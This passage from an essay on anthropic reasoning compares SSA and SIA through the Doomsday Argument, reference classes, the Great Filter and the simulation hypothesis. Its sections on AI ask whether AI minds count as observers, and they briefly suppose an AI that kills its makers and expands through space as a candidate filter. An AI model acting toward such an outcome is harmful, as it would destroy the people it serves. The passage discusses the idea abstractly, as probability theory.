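In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom uses a wider class for cases like the equal-numbers one. On Carlsmith's reading, he would therefore need different classes for two cases that differ only in how many other people have red jackets if the coin lands heads. Nothing in the theory seems to justify using different classes except the answers this gives. Keeping the narrow class is worse, because someone who follows SSA then can't learn from an observation that was a million times more common on one hypothesis than on the other. Bostrom introduced SSA to make that kind of learning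 possible.

### The minimal reference class

Some defenders of SSA accept the result. They use the minimal reference class, so they don't have to draw a boundary between people and chimpanzees, and they avoid the odd predictions about coins and boulders. The drawback is that their credence stays at 1/2 in the equal-numbers case.

A forum post, *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?*, explains how defenders of SSA with the minimal reference class (mrcSSA) can justify not updating on having a red jacket. In the usual argument for updating, the evidence is that *I* have a red jacket. Defenders of the minimal class reply that the evidence is only that *someone* in a white room has a red jacket, which was certain however the coin landed, so there is nothing to update on.

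The position is consistent, and it may attract people who think there is no further fact about which of several identical people you are. But it brings back the problem of the very large universe. If every observation occurs somewhere, then every theory makes it certain that someone made yours, and your measurement of the radiation is not evidence for one theory over another. Someone who accepts the minimal class has to give up on testing such theories or find another way to do it.

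Neal abandons reference classes altogether but also takes the evidence to be about someone. In his method, *full non-indexical conditioning*, you update on the fact that somebody has exactly your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. Such a detailed set of memories is unlikely to occur at all, and it is more likely to occur if there are more people. If each of N people has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the probability that at least one does is

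1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε.

A theory with twice as many people who might have had your memories therefore gets twice the support, as under SIA.

A small example shows how the amount of detail matters. God creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and independently gives each person one of k equally likely sets of memories. The probability that somebody has your memories is 1/k on heads and 2/k − 1/k² on tails. Given that somebody has them, the probability of heads is therefore 1/(3 − 1/k). This is 1/2 with one possible set of memories, 2/5 with two, and with very many it is close to 1/3, which is SIA's answer.

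The approximation fails once the universe is so large that, on every theory, somebody almost certainly has your memories. Neal therefore considers only universes small enough that exact duplicates are unlikely, and warns that extreme thought experiments can produce spurious paradoxes. Carlsmith cites Arntzenius and Dorr's objection that there is no good reason to ignore larger universes. This restriction also leaves Bostrom's original problem unsolved.

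Neal distinguishes two versions of the Presumptuous Philosopher. If the two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers occur, he thinks we should favour the one with the higher density. If they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion from the case.

### Does a large enough class solve the problem?

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that adds an SSA-style factor to Neal's. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask how likely it is that Alice exists *and* is the one selected from the reference class:

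P(exists and selected) = P(exists) × P(selected, given that she exists) ≈ nε × 1/r.

Since ε is the same on every hypothesis, this is proportional to n/r, as in SSA. The talk of selection is figurative, as it is for Bostrom.

Brewer and colleagues apply this to the abundance of life. Suppose Alice knows almost nothing about the probability that life arises on a suitable planet, so she spreads her prior evenly over its orders of magnitude. With Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent sure that the probability is above one in a thousand. With the selection factor, she learns only that observers were reasonably likely to arise somewhere, which is what Bostrom concluded from his telepathic aliens.

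They also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wants to compare the populations of Wales and the United States. If the class is everyone in those two countries, her evidence favours hypotheses on which the Welsh are a large share of the class. If the class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the formula has a different denominator. The Welsh share of this larger class is the British share of the class multiplied by the Welsh share of the British. Alice's evidence bears on both shares, but if they are independent in her prior, she can estimate either without the other, so widening the class does not change her answer to the original question. A class that is too small changes the answer. If Alice puts only herself in it, the denominator disappears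 and the method reduces to Neal's.

This doesn't solve the chimpanzee case, where God creates one person and nine chimpanzees on heads and ten people on tails. The formula reduces to n/r, so heads still gets 1/2 without chimpanzees in the class and 1/11 with them. Widening the class multiplies the probability of Alice's evidence by the share of the class who are people, and here the coin alone determines that share. Brewer and colleagues themselves show that such a factor can be ignored only if it is independent of what you are trying to find out.

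They could reply that a class of people is too small for this question, because the coin also determines how many chimpanzees there are. But suppose that God also creates ninety ants on tails. If the class contains only people and chimpanzees, the probability of heads is still 1/11. If it also contains ants, people are a tenth of the class on both outcomes, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. You would therefore have to know whether ants count to know when the class is large enough, and Brewer and colleagues allow that even rocks could in principle be members of a reference class.

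## What the two rules imply about human extinction and AI

The Doomsday Argument uses SSA to forecast human extinction. The physicist Brandon Carter formulated it in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie later defended it at length. If humanity flourishes for a very long time, almost everyone who ever lives will be born after you, which makes you unusually early, but your position is not unusual if humanity ends soon.

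Carlsmith compares two futures. In "doom soon", humans die out after about 200 billion of them have lived. In "doom later", about 200 trillion live. Suppose the ordinary evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and so on makes you 10 per cent confident of doom soon and 90 per cent confident of doom later. The two worlds contain the same number of people with your evidence, because they differ only in who comes after you. If the reference class is all humans, your share of it is a thousand times larger in the doom-soon world, so under SSA the odds of doom soon against doom later are

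0.1 × 1,000 : 0.9 × 1 = 100 : 0.9.

Under SSA, the probability of doom soon rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent. Under SIA, it stays at 10 per cent, because SIA weights worlds only by the number of people in your epistemic situation, and that number is the same in both worlds.

Most versions of the argument start from your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. Carlsmith doesn't think they need to, since what matters is how many members of the reference class lack your evidence. But birth rank helps to show that SIA isn't simply optimistic. If you had no idea when you were born, SIA would give doom soon a probability of about 0.01 per cent, because the doom-later world would contain a thousand times as many people you might be. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion people rules out all but a thousandth of those in the doom-later world and brings the probability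 back to 10 per cent.

Brewer and colleagues reach a conclusion close to SSA's. Their reasoner, Alice, is the kth human born. If N humans ever live, she can exist only if N is at least k, and her chance of being the one selected is 1/N. They say this "mildly downweights" very large values of N, but the size of the effect depends on which values are compared. In Carlsmith's case it is a factor of a thousand. If you instead spread your prior evenly over the orders of magnitude of N, then after updating on your birth rank, the probability that N exceeds x times k is 1/x. With k at 50 billion, you would give a 5 per cent chance to more than a trillion humans ever living, and a one in 4,000 chance to more than 200 trillion.

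The same reasoning also applies to the past. The last survivor of a catastrophe could argue that few people had ever lived, since otherwise it would be surprising to be the last. Brewer and colleagues accept this, and add that the survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived, all much like us. Someone who follows SSA would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong.

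### Coins, boulders and Adam's dinner

Two cases Carlsmith uses against SSA, the fair coin that God has yet to toss and the boulder rolling towards the puppy, have the same structure as the Doomsday Argument. In each, one outcome leaves you the only person, and the other adds a huge number of people you know you are not. The table compares these cases with the two futures for humanity, assuming that everyone is in the reference class.

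| Smaller world | Size of smaller world | Size of larger world | Prior for smaller world | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom soon | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 10% | 99.1% | 10% |
| The coin lands heads | 1 | 1,000,001 | 50% | 99.9999% | 50% |
| The boulder swerves | 1 | about a trillion | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

The 10 per cent chance of doom soon is a judgement that may be poor. But the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet, so near-certainty about how it will land seems much harder to justify. Carlsmith points out that someone who accepts both SSA and evidential decision theory would even pay for access to the button that creates the trillion people, because having it would be good news for the puppy. A causal decision theorist wouldn't pay, because resolving to press the button doesn't cause the boulder to swerve. But if they accepted SSA and had resolved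 to press it anyway, they would still expect the boulder to swerve.

Bostrom had already described similar cases about Adam and Eve. In one, a serpent tells them that a pregnancy is extremely unlikely because it would lead to billions of descendants. In another, Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past his cave, and then waits, expecting the deer to come. Bostrom replied that Adam has no strange causal power over deer, and that probabilistic reasoning will always mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein answers that the problem is that Adam shouldn't have expected the deer in the first place, not that he will be disappointed.

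Ćirković suggests that perhaps Adam should instead expect the plan to fall through, so that he never has many descendants and no improbable deer has to appear. Adelstein replies with a case in which the improbable event is the most likely way for the population to stay small. A random number generator picks a number from 1 to 50, a device will destroy the world if the number is 47, and humanity faces few other threats. With Carlsmith's population figures, the odds of 47 under SSA are 0.02 × 1,000 to 0.98, a probability of about 95 per cent. This case seems to me the most useful because it is about human extinction and the risk has a known probability. Anyone who accepts the Doomsday Argument for ordinary risks needs to explain why it shouldn't apply here.

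### Can a different reference class block the argument?

A defender of SSA can avoid all these results by leaving later people out of the reference class. If the class contains only people alive now, it is the same size in both futures, and the probability of doom soon stays at 10 per cent. Adelstein finds this parochial and argues that it conflicts with ordinary updating.

Suppose Adam doesn't know that he is the first human. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that 10 billion people live in total. He then learns that he is the first human. He was certain to be first if nobody else ever lives, but had only a one-in-10-billion chance of being first otherwise, so he should become almost certain that he will have no descendants. If God now promises to create Eve, and through her billions of people, unless twenty coins all land heads, Adam should expect twenty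 heads, with odds of about 9,500 to one in favour.

Adam would be inconsistent if he refused to update when he hears the voice. If it had told him that he was a later human, he would have become certain of the larger population. Since that answer would have raised his confidence, the other answer has to lower it. Otherwise he could predict, before hearing anything, that his confidence would go up on average, and he should have raised it already.

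Adelstein concludes that every view except SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument. I think this is a little too strong. Adelstein's argument works against anyone who updates in the ordinary way and gives larger populations no initial advantage. It doesn't refute someone who gives up ordinary updating, as Bostrom does when he lets the reference class change with what you know, although it does show the drawbacks of doing so. It also doesn't apply to Armstrong's method of making decisions without anthropic probabilities.

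The argument can also fail if the reference class is very large. Suppose the universe contains 200 quadrillion alien observers in either future, and the class includes them. Adding 200 trillion humans then increases the class by only a tenth of one per cent, so the probability of doom soon stays very close to 10 per cent. But when nearly everyone in the class is an outsider, r hardly changes from one hypothesis to another, so n/r is nearly proportional to n. SSA then gives the same answer as SIA in the Presumptuous Philosopher case, which is supposed to count most heavily against SIA.

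### Do AI minds count?

Most of the minds in a long future might be brain emulations, which are detailed computer models of particular human brains, or AI systems that aren't modeled on any particular person. Whether they belong to the reference class makes a large difference under SSA. Carlsmith notes that if everyone in the larger future is an emulation, and emulations aren't in the class, there is no Doomsday Argument. Bostrom has expressed interest in this kind of response, but Carlsmith considers it ad hoc to choose a class because it avoids the argument.

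Splitting Carlsmith's 90 per cent for doom later into two parts shows how much depends on the choice. A future with 200 trillion humans gets 60 per cent, and one in which the total number of humans stops at 200 billion and 200 trillion AI minds follow gets 30 per cent. In this example, you know that you are a biological human.

| Future | Prior, and SIA | SSA, humans only | SSA, humans and AI minds |
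|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion humans, then nobody | 10% | 25% | 99.1% |
| 200 trillion humans | 60% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 200 billion humans, then 200 trillion AI minds | 30% | 75% | 0.3% |

On both versions of SSA, biological humans almost certainly die out early. AI minds probably replace us if the reference class includes only humans, but almost certainly don't if it includes AI minds too. Adelstein points out more generally that when future people are too different from you to be in your reference class, SSA implies only that there won't be many more people like you, which is compatible with civilisation continuing. Whether the bottom row counts as extinction would then depend on what the AI minds are, since many people would call it survival if they were emulations of our descendants.

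Brewer and colleagues would say that a class of only humans is too small for a question about AI minds. They also deny that the class must contain only conscious beings, so on their view we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether large language models are conscious. We still need to decide which computer programs to count, and how many of them make one observer.

The argument would also apply to an AI. A forum post, *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, points out that if the number of AI models keeps growing exponentially, an AI considering its place in the sequence will find itself exceptionally early. If it followed SSA with AIs as its reference class, it would have reason to expect that growth to stop.

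SIA avoids these questions because AI minds don't affect n if you know you aren't one of them, no matter how many there are or whether they are conscious. An AI mind matters under SIA only if it might have exactly your evidence, as a simulated person might.

### SIA and the Great Filter

SIA also has a pessimistic implication, based on the absence of any visible alien civilisation. Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that there must be a Great Filter, one or more steps that lifeless matter extremely rarely gets past on the way to becoming a civilisation visible across space. The filter might be behind us, for instance because life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours are common but almost none go on to spread. Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA favours a filter ahead of us.

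Suppose one planet in ten billion produces a visible civilisation, and consider two explanations. With an early filter, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and a tenth of those become visible. With a late filter, one in a million reaches our stage, and one in 10,000 of those becomes visible. Both fit the empty sky equally well, but the late filter gives a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage. If you first thought the two equally likely, SIA makes you 99.9 per cent confident that the filter is late. The chance that our own civilisation will become visible falls from about 5 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

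A later post, *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, is about why SIA avoids the ordinary Doomsday Argument but not this one. In the ordinary argument, the two futures differ only in the people who come later, and you already know you aren't one of them. Early and late filters differ in how many civilisations reach our stage, and yours might be any of them. Hanson found the argument convincing, and in *Very Bad News* he drastically raised his estimate of existential risk. Adelstein agrees that it may be bad news but doesn't count it against SIA, because it involves nothing like a deer arriving on cue.

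Another post, *SIA won't doom you*, objects that Grace's model leaves out time. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, and an empty sky is evidence of a filter only if other civilisations have had long enough to arise and spread. A more detailed model by Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, includes the date. Let α be the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and q the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. Civilisations like ours then appear at a rate of α/q. We could have arisen only in a part of the universe that nobody had yet overrun, so the probability of our being here now is proportional to

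(α/q) × exp(−αv³s),

where v is the speed of expansion and s is a number fixed by the history of the universe. SIA therefore favours a higher α until expanding civilisations leave too little room for us. With a prior spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of α, the chance that at least one of them is far enough away not to have reached us, but close enough for its light to have done so, is 1 − v³/c³, where c is the speed of light. This is 87.5 per cent if they expand at half the speed of light, and 27 per cent at nine-tenths.

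Olson averages over q to estimate α, but the factor of 1/q is Grace's argument in another form. When fewer civilisations expand, more of them can reach our stage before the universe fills up. If q is equally likely beforehand to be one in ten or one in 10,000, SIA favours one in 10,000 by a thousand to one. So accounting for time doesn't by itself remove the pessimistic result.

### Could AI be the filter?

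Bostrom once listed AI as a candidate for a late filter, but Grace pointed out in 2010 that an AI which destroyed its makers and then spread through space would be as visible as they would have been. Such an AI would not explain why we see no other civilisations. In Olson's terms, a civilisation replaced by such an AI still counts as one that expanded.

SIA therefore makes both this kind of AI catastrophe and human settlement of space less likely. In the example with the early and late filters, the 0.02 per cent chance of becoming visible includes both outcomes. SIA shifts probability towards whatever keeps civilisations from becoming visible, which could include an AI that killed everyone and then did not expand into space. *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) lists other possibilities, not all of them fatal: space travel may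 be impossible for civilisations like ours, they may destroy themselves, or hidden aliens may suppress them.

Grace's point about AI is easy to overstate. Without SIA, the filter may well be behind us, in which case the empty sky is very weak evidence about what happens to the rare civilisations that reach our stage. An expanding AI could destroy every one of them, and we would still see nothing if those civilisations were far enough away.

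### Simulations, and why Carlsmith holds back

Xu and Shulman argue that SIA doesn't lead us to expect a late filter, because another hypothesis implies far more people in our position. A civilisation that had spread through space could use its resources to simulate enormous numbers of people at our stage, each with evidence like ours. A late filter adds only the people who evolve naturally on planets, so SIA favours the simulation hypothesis more strongly. On this view, we are probably simulated, and at least one civilisation got past the filter. Xu, who wrote the post from interviews with Shulman, says that neither of them endorses SIA and they prefer something closer to Armstrong's decision theory.

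Being simulated might not improve our prospects. Simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take much more computing power than simulating one that stays on a single planet, so most simulations might stop before anyone in them reached other stars. Carlsmith thinks living in a simulation might be better news than doom soon, but that it would "hardly be a return to normalcy".

Carlsmith relies on neither the late filter nor the simulation argument, because he thinks neither follows SIA far enough. If we favour hypotheses by population, the most likely one is probably not a civilisation that simulates people at our stage in general. The alternatives include a civilisation that simulates only your present experience, and worlds containing absurd numbers of hidden realms full of people like you.

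His other reason is that SIA makes us certain the universe is infinite. To say that a late filter or a simulating civilisation means *more* people like us, we would need to compare infinite populations reliably, and he doesn't think we can. Adelstein also uses infinity against Grace's argument, since an infinite universe contains the same number of people like us whether the filter is early or late.

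This difficulty damages Grace's argument and Xu and Shulman's more than it damages SIA's answer to the ordinary Doomsday Argument. Those two arguments work only if one world contains more people like us than another. SIA's answer requires only that adding people after us doesn't change how many people are in our position, which is easier to believe even if the universe is infinite.
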